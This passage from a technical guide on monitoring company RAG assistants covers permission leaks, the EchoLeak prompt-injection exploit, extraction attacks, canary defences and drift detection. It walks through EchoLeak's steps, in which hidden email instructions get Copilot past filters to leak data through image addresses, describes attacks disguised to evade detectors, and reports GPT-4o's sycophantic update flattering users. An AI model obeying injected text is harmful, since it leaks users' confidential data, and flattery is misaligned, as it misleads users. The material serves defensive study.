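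If several customers' data share one index, a user can deliberately retrieve another customer's data. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) describes a query written so that its embedding lands close to that data. Giving each customer a separate index prevents this, as long as the software always searches the right one.

Permissions can also be out of date. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) measured an average delay of 3.54 milliseconds between an update to a document's metadata and the matching update to its embedding. Few leaks would happen in that time, but if a company copies permissions into its index once a night, they can be out of date for up to 24 hours. An employee who leaves the personnel department at nine in the morning could still search salaries until that night's update.

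### Comparing every passage with the user's rights

The most direct check is to look up, for each passage the search returns, whether the user may open the original document now. The assistant reads about 3,000,000 texts a day, so this takes about 35 lookups a second. The lookup should go to the file server or mail system that holds the original, because a check that uses the permissions in the index will repeat the filter's mistakes.

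Leakage also depends on where the permission filter runs. In a simulation of 1,000 queries, *Beyond Similarity Search* found a leakage rate of 0.2% when application code filtered the results after the search, under conditions that imitated real software bugs. The rate was zero when the database itself applied the permissions to each row. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of RAG defences, says this approach eliminates such leaks. The simulation is too small to establish that, because the difference is only two leaks against none, and by the rule of three, zero leaks in 1,000 queries is consistent with a leakage rate of up to 0.3%. A stronger reason to filter in the database is that a bug in the application cannot leak a forbidden row if the database never returns it.

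Filters that infer permissions from the text do much worse than exact checks. The survey reports that confidentiality filters' recall fell to 74.35% when users left the project's name out of their questions. Exact checks depend on correct labels, and the survey found some defences remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of document labels were wrong.

Even a correct permission check misses several kinds of leak. If somebody has shared the salary spreadsheet with the whole company by mistake, the check will let an intern open it. If the assistant searches under its own account, which can open everything, the check must use the intern's permissions. The reply may also have more than one reader. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that every intended recipient must have the right to see the content, so a manager's question in a group chat should not bring in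 documents that others in the chat cannot open.

### The Copilot labelling fault

In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat summarised confidential emails despite policies meant to prevent it. Companies can label an email as confidential and set a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that stops Copilot from processing anything with that label. According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), the policy failed for items in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders did not appear to be affected, and Microsoft attributed the failure to a "code issue".

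Customers first reported the fault on 21 January. Microsoft's service advisory, CW1226324, is dated 3 February, and a fix was reaching customers by 10 February. TechInformed notes that public copies of the incident record do not show when the fault began or how many organisations and emails it affected.

It is also unclear how much harm the fault caused, if any. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026) says that the fault led to privacy breaches, but an AI system generated that summary. Sent and draft messages normally belong to the person who is asking, so many users may have seen only summaries of their own mail. The fault is still an incident because it broke a security rule.

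Checking each retrieved passage against the user's access rights would probably have found nothing, because users may read their own mail. The policy restricted only what Copilot could process. In the retrieval layer, confidential items appeared among the sources for an answer. An automatic check for labels on those sources could have caught the fault, but customers noticed it first.

A simple test could also have found the fault. After the fix had arrived, Office365ITPros sent a message labelled as confidential about a fictitious "Project Bunny", then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content. A company that ran this test every day, with one labelled message in each mail folder, would probably detect such a fault within a day of its appearance.

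### Looking for secrets in the reply

Software can also search replies for personal data and secrets. Like other signature matching, this works best on text with a fixed form, such as an access key. Payment card numbers include a check digit, which rules out about nine in ten random numbers of the right length. The rest would still match, so a company with 16-digit order numbers would get many false alarms.

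To a pattern-matching filter, a salary of 52,000 euros looks like any other number. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) gives the example of a medical assistant that answers a question about the side effects of radiation therapy and includes details that identify a patient. A filter might find the patient's telephone number, but not a description of her job, village and illness. It can also miss a number that the model has spelled out in words or translated.

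Many matches for personal data are legitimate. For example, a customer with a broken kettle needs to see her own address to confirm where the replacement should go. The software therefore has to check whether the data belongs to her account, which is easy for an address in an order record but hard for a name in a long email.

Another approach measures how much of the reply overlaps with the retrieved passages, but legitimate answers overlap too, because RAG bases answers on those passages. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* that similarity in meaning cannot separate proper use of a document from disclosure, because the difference is the user's intent. Overlap in wording is easier to measure, but an attacker can avoid it by having the model paraphrase or encode the text.

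### EchoLeak and outgoing requests

A reply can leak data to someone who never sees the reply. If it contains an image, the reader's browser requests the image from an address in the reply, and that address can include stolen text. The server that receives the request records the address, including the text. Monitoring software can extract every link and image address from a reply, check each destination against a list of permitted sites, and flag addresses that contain long or unusual strings. It can apply the same checks to the requests the app sends.

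EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot with the official number CVE-2025-32711, got past checks of this kind. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from the account by Aim Labs, the research group that discovered it:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email with hidden instructions for Copilot. The wording resembles an ordinary request to a colleague, so Microsoft's injection classifier does not flag it.
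2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and the search retrieves the email along with internal files.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts confidential text into an image address in its reply. Microsoft's filter removes outside links written in the usual format, but not in the less common one that the attacker chose.
4. The employee's app loads the image automatically.
5. The app blocks images from unknown sites. The attacker's address therefore goes through a Microsoft Teams service that the app trusts, and this service fetches the outside address.

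Reports call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click a link. Kumar and colleagues add that the employee still has to ask Copilot something, because the question triggers the retrieval.

Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft deployed a fix in May and published its advisory on 11 June. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports that Microsoft said attackers did not access sensitive user data. EchoLeak is therefore a demonstrated exploit with no documented harm to a customer. A lack of complaints would be weak evidence that no one was harmed, because a victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

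The evidence was spread over three layers. The retrieval record would show an outside email next to internal files, the output would contain an image address with company text in it, and the network record would show a trusted Teams service fetching an unfamiliar site. None of these is proof on its own, because employees often ask about outside emails and Teams routinely fetches outside pages. The combination in one trace is much rarer, but outside researchers, rather than monitoring, found the flaw.

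Willison (2025) writes that similar attacks had already appeared in a dozen products. He attributes them to a combination of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. If a company cannot remove the first two, it can stop its app from loading any outside images. That is more reliable than trying to recognise every suspicious address, though the assistant could still send data out through its own email tool.

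### Collecting documents one question at a time

An attacker can also extract a collection slowly through the chat window. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested six published attacks, giving each 200 requests against systems built on scientific papers, medical texts, company emails or financial questions. It scored leakage as a percentage of the maximum, which an attack would reach if every request retrieved only new passages and the model repeated all of them.

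The score depends on how many new passages the requests retrieve and how often the model repeats them. Multiplying the two gives a close estimate of total leakage. On the company emails, one attack scored 88.3% against Gemini 3 Flash and 6.8% against DeepSeek-V3. Its requests retrieved many new passages in both cases, but Gemini repeated retrieved text every time and DeepSeek only 12% of the time. Models that were better at following instructions tended to leak more, so a model update can increase the risk even if the documents and filters stay the same.

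Zhang and colleagues then added two detectors to a system running DeepSeek-V3 on the financial data. The first uses a language model to judge the intent of each request, and the second blocks replies that overlap too much with the retrieved text. They also rewrote the attacks so that each request looked like an ordinary task.

| Attacks | No detector | Request detector | Request and reply detectors |
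|---|---|---|---|
| Six original attacks | 7.3–57.5% | 0.2–2.0% | Not given |
| The same attacks, disguised | Not given | 11.3–59.6% | 3.2–30.0% |

These percentages measure leakage, not the detectors' miss rates. But they show that a detector can appear to catch nearly all requests that openly demand a copy of the text and still let disguised ones through.

Some attacks don't ask the system to copy its documents. In *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026) tested six extraction methods against four defences. One method, IKEA, asks natural questions about one topic after another and collects the answers. A detector that judged the intent of each question was ineffective against it, but in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, a similar detector cut IKEA's leakage from 13.6% to 0.3%. The two studies used different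 documents and measures, so a company should test its own detector on natural questions before relying on either result.

Qi and colleagues also tried discarding passages that matched a question poorly. This worked well against attacks that used strings of odd words, whose similarity scores clustered around 0.2, and less well against IKEA, whose scores were around 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 or more stopped nearly all the attacks but also discarded many passages that honest users needed.

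### Canary strings

A canary is a planted record or string that has no legitimate use, so its appearance signals a leak. Xie and colleagues' defence, CanaryRAG, adds random strings to the retrieved passages before the model reads them. These strings should not appear in a normal answer, but they often do when the model copies a passage. The software holds back the latest few words as the model writes its reply, and stops the reply if a canary appears.

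An attacker could hide the canaries by telling the model to leave out odd strings or encode the whole reply. CanaryRAG therefore runs the model a second time on the same passages, with the user's request inside an instruction to reveal the canaries. They normally appear in this second reply, so if too many are missing, the request has probably interfered with them and CanaryRAG raises an alert. This resembles the known-answer test for prompt injection.

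| Attack | Detected with one run | Detected with both runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard extraction | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Attacker suppresses the canaries | 51.8% | 94.1% |
| Attacker encodes or rewrites the output | 23.4% | 95.6% |

In both adapted attacks, the attacker also delayed the extraction until the end of a harmless task to evade the second run. Xie and colleagues designed both the attacks and the defence, and they tested these attacks on only one system, a medical assistant with 500 passages and a small model. Between 0.08% and 0.15% of legitimate questions triggered a false alarm, which would mean 800 to 1,500 false alarms a day for the company assistant. The second run also nearly doubled the computation required.

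CanaryRAG detects copying, but its developers say that protecting individual facts is outside its scope. If the intern asks what one colleague earns and the model answers in a single sentence, no canary will appear. Xie and colleagues also advise against putting highly confidential material, such as secret industrial processes, into any RAG system.

### Canary documents

A company can also plant whole documents, such as a file about a supplier that does not exist, and raise an alert when the search retrieves one. Suppose k of the N documents in a collection are canaries, and an attacker takes m documents at random. The chance of retrieving at least one canary is

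1 − (1 − k/N)^m

With 100 canaries among 100,000 documents, each document the attacker takes has a 0.1% chance of being a canary. After taking 1,000 documents, the attacker has a 37% chance (0.999^1,000) of having missed every canary, so the chance of detection is about 63%. The chance of detection reaches 95% only after about 3,000 documents. To reach 95% by the thousandth document, the company would need about 300 canaries.

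Targeted extraction lowers these chances because the attacker isn't taking documents at random. Suppose an attacker retrieves all 500 documents about pay and nothing else. The chance of detection is 39% if the company placed its canaries at random, but close to zero if its only canaries are files about invented suppliers. Making 20 of the 500 pay documents canaries would give an 87% chance of detection after the attacker had retrieved only 50. Someone who looks up one colleague by name will still retrieve the real record and no canary.

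Honest users can retrieve canaries too. If 5,000 employees each retrieve 200 different documents a month, and canaries turn up as often as any other document, about 18% of employees will retrieve at least one, causing about 900 false alerts a month. A canary is useful only if broad extraction retrieves it and ordinary questions rarely do. If ordinary use retrieved canaries a hundredth as often, there would be about ten false alerts a month. Before acting on any alerts, the company can measure this rate by planting the canaries and counting how often they turn up.

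### Counting what each account has seen

A third method counts how many different documents the search has retrieved for each account over the past 30 days. *Systematization of Knowledge* recommends watching for unusual access patterns, such as one customer's queries repeatedly hitting another's data. Suppose ten of the 5,000 employees retrieve more than 1,000 different documents in a typical month because their work as lawyers or auditors requires it. An alert at 1,000 documents, or 1% of the collection, would lead to ten reviews a month. Comparing employees with others in the same job would allow a lower limit for warehouse staff than for lawyers.

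If every question retrieves three new texts, an attacker reaches the limit after 334 questions. In practice, many texts will be repeats. In the tests by Qi and colleagues, about a quarter of the texts IKEA's questions retrieved were new. At that rate, the attacker would need about 1,360 questions, though the share of new texts would depend on the collection.

A patient attacker could stay below the limit. The assistant's accounts average 20 requests a day, and an attacker who made no more than that would collect only about 440 documents in 30 days. Several people could also split the requests across their accounts. Canary documents help in both cases because they work regardless of how fast documents leave or through which account.

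### What these checks cannot decide

Users can sometimes work out a secret by combining pieces of information, even when no single document reveals it. Suppose the intern may read the monthly staffing report, which gives each team's total payroll and lists new employees. If a team's annual payroll rises from 150,000 to 195,000 euros in the month when one person joins, the new colleague earns 45,000. The intern was allowed to read every document he used, and he may have done the subtraction in his head. A company could test for this by using an ordinary account to ask the assistant for known secrets, but nobody can list every combination of harmless documents in advance.

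A user may also have a right to the data but a bad reason for wanting it. *Protection Is Not One Event* makes the general point that preventing unauthorised retrieval does nothing about a user who is authorised. A salesman who is about to join a competitor can ask the assistant for a summary of each of his customers, and his requests may look the same as preparation for a series of meetings. A sudden rise in the number of customers he looks up is a reason to have someone check, but it doesn't prove theft.

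Monitoring can itself leak data. If traces include the retrieved passages, the log gradually becomes a second copy of the company's most sensitive documents. An engineer who isn't allowed to open the salary spreadsheet might read it there while investigating a slow response. A detector that finds an access key in a reply and quotes it in an alert to 40 people spreads the key further. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) treats shared logging as a separate leakage route and proposes a rate for measuring it.

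The company can reduce this risk by having the trace store each document's identifier and version instead of the document's text. An investigator with the right permissions can then open the original, if the company keeps old versions. The company still needs the raw replies, but it can encrypt them, delete them after a fixed period, and record who reads them. It should also include the log store in its permission tests and mask secrets in alerts.

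### A strict objective and a statistical one

Monitoring for permission errors can have an unusually strict objective because the system already has a record of which documents each user may see. Gradual extraction needs a statistical objective, since innocent and malicious users can ask the same questions.

| Field | Permission errors | Gradual extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The search selects a passage that the user or another recipient may not open, or that a label bars the assistant from processing | Someone uses the assistant to copy at least 1,000 internal documents within 90 days without a work reason |
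| Unit | One retrieved passage, 3,000,000 a day | One employee account in one month, 5,000 a month |
| Recall at a stated false-positive rate | At least 99.9%, while flagging at most 0.001% of permitted passages | At least 70% of extraction attempts, while flagging at most 0.4% of other accounts |
| Time limit | Before the model reads the passage | One day after the account passes the limit or retrieves a canary |
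| Alert budget | 30 a day, with alerts about the same folder grouped together | 25 accounts a month |
| Action | Withhold the passage; find other replies that used it; correct the permission or the filter | Slow the account's searches; a trained reviewer compares them with the employee's work |
| Owner | Head of security | Head of security |
| Retest date | Every day with a small set; in full on 1 March 2027, or earlier if the index or permission system changes | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the collection or search system changes |

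To support 99.9% recall, the permission check has to pass about 3,000 planted cases without a miss. Software can generate these easily by creating test accounts and documents with known rights. The cases must cover different folders, file types, labels and recent changes in access. Three thousand test messages in the inbox would not have revealed the Copilot fault, which affected only sent and draft mail. The recall objective also doesn't cover permissions that are wrong at the source, so the company needs a separate, regular review of files that are open to everyone.

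For gradual extraction, testers can simulate 100 attempts, 50 of them fast and from one account, and 50 slow or split between accounts. The count should catch nearly all the fast ones. If the other 50 take documents at random, canaries should catch about 63% of those attempts, for a total of about 82. The detector passes if it catches at least 78, which supports a recall of at least 70% with 95% confidence. Attempts aimed at one subject, such as pay, need a separate test because the result depends on whether the company planted canaries among documents on that subject.

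## Model drift

Unlike a leaked salary, drift may not be visible in any single trace, so a detector has to compare one period with another. Suppose the company assistant answers 90% of requests correctly in September and 87% in October. The wrong answers look much the same in both months, but there are 30,000 more of them a day in October.

### Four kinds of change

| What changes | Example | Visible in input statistics? | Better evidence |
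|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs | In December, twice as many customers ask about deliveries | Yes | The topics themselves |
| The correct answer | The refund period drops from 60 days to 30 | No | Answers graded against the current policy |
| The model or its instructions | The provider updates the model, or a colleague adds "keep replies short" to the standing instructions | No | The same questions asked before and after |
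| The serving system | Some requests go to wrongly configured servers | No | Replies sorted by server and software version |

Bad answers can later affect the inputs, for example when confused customers ask again, but only after the answers have started to cause harm. A company that tracks only what customers ask will miss most of the changes listed in the table.

Practitioners have no settled method for detecting model drift. In Rao and colleagues' workshops, participants asked how to tell when a model has become stale. They also wanted "deviation thresholds", meaning agreed distances from a baseline that would trigger a review.

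### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) measures how far the mix of inputs has moved. Software sorts requests into groups and compares each group's share in a reference period, e, with its share now, a:

PSI = sum over all groups of (a − e) × ln(a / e)

Here is the calculation for the assistant's December traffic:

| Topic | Reference share | Share now | Contribution |
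|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Deliveries | 20% | 40% | 0.139 |
| Everything else | 30% | 20% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.20 |

A common rule of thumb from credit scoring treats values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a large shift, so 0.20 would be moderate. But Christmas caused this shift, and the assistant may be answering every delivery question correctly. The index would be zero after the cut in the refund period if customers kept asking the same questions.

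The index works only if the groups stay the same and none is empty, because an empty group would leave the logarithm with no finite value. The rule of thumb doesn't account for sample size. With ten groups and 100 requests in each period, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.18. With a million requests a day, chance hardly matters, but the rule can miss changes in rare topics. If questions about a dangerous kettle fault rise from 0.1% to 1% of traffic, there are 9,000 more of them a day, but the index is only 0.02.

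### Two-sample tests on embeddings

Topic groups can miss a change in wording or a subject that nobody listed. A two-sample test on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent meaning, doesn't need groups. It takes 1,000 requests from the reference period and 1,000 from this week, then calculates the average similarity within each set and between the two. If both sets come from the same mix of requests, the three averages should be about the same.

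To test whether a gap is larger than chance would produce, the software pools the 2,000 requests, splits them randomly into two sets, and measures the gap again. It repeats this 1,000 times. If ten of the random splits produce a gap at least as large as the original, the p-value is about 1%.

This procedure assumes that the requests are independent. Messages from the same session resemble each other, so the sample should include only one per session. Both sets must also go through the same version of the embedding model, or the test will detect the new version instead of a change in the requests. For a single number such as reply length, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It makes no assumption about their shape, but the values must be independent.

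A small p-value doesn't mean a change is important, because a large enough sample will make almost any difference statistically significant. Conversely, a serious error may barely affect the embeddings. For example, "You have 60 days to return it" and "You have 30 days to return it" are close in meaning by most measures, even though one of them gives the wrong deadline.

### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

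The most direct measure of drift is the share of correct answers, but calculating it requires labels that record what the correct answers were. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, these labels are often late, costly or entirely unavailable. For example, the company might learn that a refund was improper only when the accounts department checks it a month later.

In the meantime, the company can estimate accuracy by averaging the model's confidence scores. If answers with 90% confidence have been right 90% of the time, an average score of 90% suggests 90% accuracy. But the scores can stop matching accuracy when the facts change. After the refund period changes, the model may give "60 days" the same confidence score as before, so the estimate stays the same while those answers become wrong.

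Another way to estimate accuracy is to apply old accuracy figures to the new mix of questions. Suppose the assistant answers 95% of delivery questions and 80% of warranty questions correctly. If warranty questions rise from 30% to 60% of traffic and delivery questions make up the rest, expected accuracy falls from 90.5% to 86%. This method handles a change in inputs well, but it assumes that accuracy within each topic has stayed the same.

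The company could also have a second model grade the answers, and correct for that model's known errors. Suppose the grading model marks 80% of wrong answers as wrong, along with 5% of right ones. If 10% of answers are wrong, it will mark 12.5% as wrong. If an update then makes it mark 7% of right answers as wrong instead of 5%, the corrected estimate rises from 10% to 12.4% although the assistant hasn't changed. The company therefore has to keep the grading model fixed and have people regularly check a sample of its grades.

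### How many answers to grade

When people grade a random sample of answers from each of two periods, the number of answers they need depends mainly on how small a drop in quality they want to detect. It also depends on the significance level and power they choose. The significance level is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, usually set at 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a real drop of the chosen size, usually set at 80%, and is analogous to recall for single incidents.

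With these values, if accuracy falls from p₁ to p₂, the number of answers needed in each period is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall from 90% to 87% requires grading 7.84 × 0.2031 / 0.0009, or about 1,770, answers per period. Detecting a fall from 90% to 89% requires about 14,700. Halving the fall roughly quadruples the number of answers needed, because the difference is squared in the denominator. At three minutes an answer, grading 1,770 answers takes about 90 hours, and grading 14,700 takes 735 hours.

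A company that already knows its baseline precisely saves about half the work. If years of audits have established a baseline of 90%, about 840 new answers are enough to detect a fall to 87%.

### Adding up small deviations with CUSUM

Instead of waiting for a full sample, the company can add up small deviations day by day. The cumulative sum method, CUSUM, does this with the formula

S today = max(0, S yesterday + x − m − k)

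where x is today's count of wrong answers, m is the normal count, and k is an allowance for chance, often set to half the rise worth detecting. The software raises an alert when S exceeds a limit h.

Suppose staff grade 200 answers a day. At 90% accuracy they find 20 wrong ones on average, and at 87% they find 26, so m is 20 and k is 3. Each day, the software adds the number of wrong answers above 23, or subtracts the number below it, but never lets the total fall below zero. With a limit of 20, the following eight days end in an alert:

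| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 22 | 19 | 27 | 25 | 28 | 26 | 29 | 27 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 11 | 14 | 20 | 24 |

A day with 29 or more wrong answers would occur by chance every month or two, so no single day is alarming. With these settings, a fall to 87% would take about a week to detect on average, and false alarms would be several years apart.

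CUSUM assumes that the normal count is right and that one day's result doesn't affect the next. If harder questions arrive every Monday, the company should give each weekday its own normal count. Otherwise a difficult week can look like a fall in performance.

### The same questions every day

The company can rule out changes in the inputs by asking the same set of questions on a schedule. If the answers get worse, the cause must be the model, its instructions, the documents, the serving system or the grading.

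Fixed questions also require a smaller sample, because each answer is compared with an earlier answer to the same question. Suppose that after an update, 4% of the questions go from right to wrong and 1% go from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by 3 percentage points. About 430 questions are enough to detect this with 80% power at 5% significance, whereas using different questions in each period would require 1,770 answers per period. If the model's answers vary a lot from run to run, more questions will switch between right and wrong by chance, and the company will need a larger set.

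Somebody has to update the expected answers when the policy changes, or the test will mark the new correct answer, "30 days", as wrong. Developers may tune the assistant to the questions they know, so the test set needs some questions they can't see. The set also goes out of date as customers start asking about new products. Input statistics help here, because a sharp rise in the index is a reason to write new questions.

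Participants in the NIST workshops also asked how often to re-evaluate and which events should trigger a re-evaluation. For a fixed set of questions that software can grade, a sensible answer is once a day and before every change to the model, instructions or documents. The questions should take the same route through the servers as customers' requests, because a test account that always reaches a healthy server will never reveal a faulty one.

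### Noticing that a rented model has changed

A company that rents its model may want to know whether the provider has changed it, even before checking whether the answers are worse. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a two-sample problem:

1. The user chooses some prompts and collects several replies to each from a trusted reference, such as published model weights or the same service at an earlier date.
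2. The user collects replies to the same prompts from the service today.
3. Software compares pairs of replies to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token.
4. It adds the average count within each set, then subtracts twice the average count between the sets. If replies match in 12 positions within each set but only 9 between them, the result is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. Without a change, it should be close to zero.
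5. It estimates by simulation or reshuffling how often chance would produce a result this large.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect watermarking and models stored at lower numerical precision, which providers use to save money. It was much less able to detect the mildest reduction in precision. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven of the services gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published weights.

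A difference that the test detects may be harmless. In one experiment, further training a model on computer code also changed its continuations of Wikipedia text enough for the test to detect. Repeated testing produces false alarms too. At a 5% significance level, an hourly test would produce about 440 a year.

Newer methods make frequent checks cheaper. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that requests a single token and records the log probabilities, the scores used to choose that token. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing. Over more than four months, the method found 37 suspected changes across 189 services. Two providers declined to share details, and one added that it makes changes regularly.

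Many services don't reveal log probabilities, so *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only the visible text. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which the most likely next tokens are so close in probability that a tiny change to the model can alter what it writes. The paper tests the method on 131 services.

A company that buys access through an intermediary has another reason to test, since the intermediary may not be serving the model it advertises. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Model Equality Testing to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. At one, the outputs sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed from those of the official services on two benchmarks. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't prove that a service is honest, because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

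### Three serving faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) shows how long a fault can last when a company's checks all miss it. On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's system began sending 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers meant for much longer texts. Users reported worse answers early that month, but Anthropic could not tell these reports from the usual variation in feedback.

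Two more faults appeared around 25 August. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious errors into code. The other sometimes excluded the most probable next token. Engineers had removed an old workaround for a problem they believed they had fixed. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in the compiler, the software that translates the model's code for the chips. That bug came and went depending on unrelated operations and even on whether debugging tools were on.

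On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing sent more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, two days later, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. About 30% of active users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted during the whole period. Some were affected repeatedly, because the system tended to send their follow-up messages to the same wrong server.

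Anthropic used benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. Its evaluations didn't capture the problems users were reporting, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to reproduce the faults.

The routing error had lasted about three weeks when Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, and 30 days when it deployed a fix on 4 September. On 2 September, Anthropic removed the change that had been corrupting text for eight days. The token-selection fault lasted about ten days on one model and 18 on another. According to a status notice Willison quotes, Opus 4.1 was degraded for 56.5 hours. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) lists the whole incident as resolved on 17 September.

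The sample-size formula helps explain the delay. If a misrouted request was 50 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer, then with 0.8% of traffic misrouted, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.4 points, say from 90% to 89.6%. Detecting that fall takes about 90,000 graded answers per period. With 16% misrouted, accuracy would fall by 8 points, and about 290 answers would be enough. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. These evaluations would also need to compare servers with each other to catch a fault while it affects only 0.8% of traffic.

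### The sycophantic update at OpenAI

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o despite a warning, but noticed the fault in it much sooner. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had combined several training changes that each looked beneficial. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, and people sometimes give better ratings to an assistant that agrees with them. The company believes the combination weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

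The evaluations before release generally looked good, and so did a trial of the new version with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results. It had no release test for sycophancy, and user approval could not replace one because sycophancy can raise approval.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began rolling back fully to the old version, which took around 24 hours. Three days is quick compared with Anthropic's three weeks, but the update reached all users at once and changed the tone of ordinary conversations. OpenAI concluded that it should block a release for poor behaviour even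 when the metrics look good.

### Later cases

In October 2025 OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its coding agent, although its main product metrics showed no problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several kinds of drift but no single large cause. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and a bug that could make replies switch language partway through affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Users were also connecting more tools, and more sessions were long enough for the software to replace the conversation with a summary, which lowered accuracy. A new feedback command helped the investigation by linking each complaint to the hardware that had produced the reply.

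Anthropic had a comparable incident in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

| Change | In use | Days | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | 34 | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Removal of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | 15 | A bug repeated the removal at every turn, so the agent became forgetful |
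| An instruction to keep replies short | 16 to 20 April | 4 | Worse code |

The company began investigating reports in early March, but at first neither its staff's use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. By 14 April the complaints had reached the press (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*). The postmortem followed nine days later.

Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and internal use all missed the bug in idle sessions. An unrelated change in how the product displayed reasoning hid the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The instruction to keep replies short had passed weeks of testing, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop.

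Anthropic says its API, the direct connection that other companies' software uses, was unaffected. Model Equality Testing through the API would therefore have found no change. To catch this kind of drift, a company has to run its fixed questions through the complete product, including long sessions and sessions that resume after an hour's pause.

### Slow changes, small groups and seasons

A detector that compares each week with the one before can miss a slow decline. Suppose the assistant's accuracy falls by 0.25 percentage points every week. Detecting the difference between two consecutive weeks would take almost 230,000 graded answers from each. After twelve weeks, accuracy has fallen by 3 percentage points, which can be detected with 1,770 graded answers per period, but only if the company has kept the original baseline instead of updating it with newer data.

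*Log Probability Tracking* uses a moving baseline of 100 measurements, or about four days of hourly checks. This works for detecting the sudden replacement of a model but could hide a gradual change. The company should keep a fixed baseline from a model version it has approved, and change that baseline only by a recorded decision.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example of slow change. Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often in metaphors, but no evaluation score collapsed. According to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1's release. After users complained that the model was overly familiar, a safety researcher who kept seeing the two words suggested including them in the review.

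Comparing the frequency of every word in a model's output with a fixed reference would reveal a habit such as overusing "goblin", even if nobody had thought to check that word. But testing 50,000 words at the 5% significance level would flag about 2,500 by chance. The software would have to use a much stricter level and rank the words still flagged by how much their use had changed.

A large drop in accuracy on a small group of requests can also be hard to see in the overall average. Suppose 2% of requests are in Portuguese, and accuracy on these drops from 90% to 60%. Overall accuracy falls by 0.6 points, and detecting that change would take about 40,000 graded answers per period. A team that grades only Portuguese answers would need about 30 per period.

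The company may not know in advance which group will suffer, and testing many groups creates false alarms. If it tests 20 groups at the 5% significance level, an average of one per period will raise a false alarm. Dividing the 5% among the groups, and so testing each at 0.25%, keeps the chance of any false alarm at about 5%, but each group then needs about 55 answers instead of 30.

To account for seasonal shifts, the company should compare December's delivery questions with those of the previous December, if it has the records. It can also check accuracy within each topic, which a change in the mix of topics does not affect. A fall in the share of correct refunds is abnormal even in January, when the number of refunds normally rises.

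### The smallest fall worth detecting

Detecting the smallest changes would take an almost unlimited number of graded answers, so the company has to choose the smallest drop it wants to detect and how long it can wait.

| Field | Live answers | Fixed questions | Customer groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Accuracy falls from 90% to 87% or lower | Accuracy on the set falls by at least 3 points | Accuracy in any of 20 groups falls from 90% to 60% or lower |
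| Unit | One week, 1,770 graded answers | One daily run of 650 questions | One group in one week, 55 graded answers |
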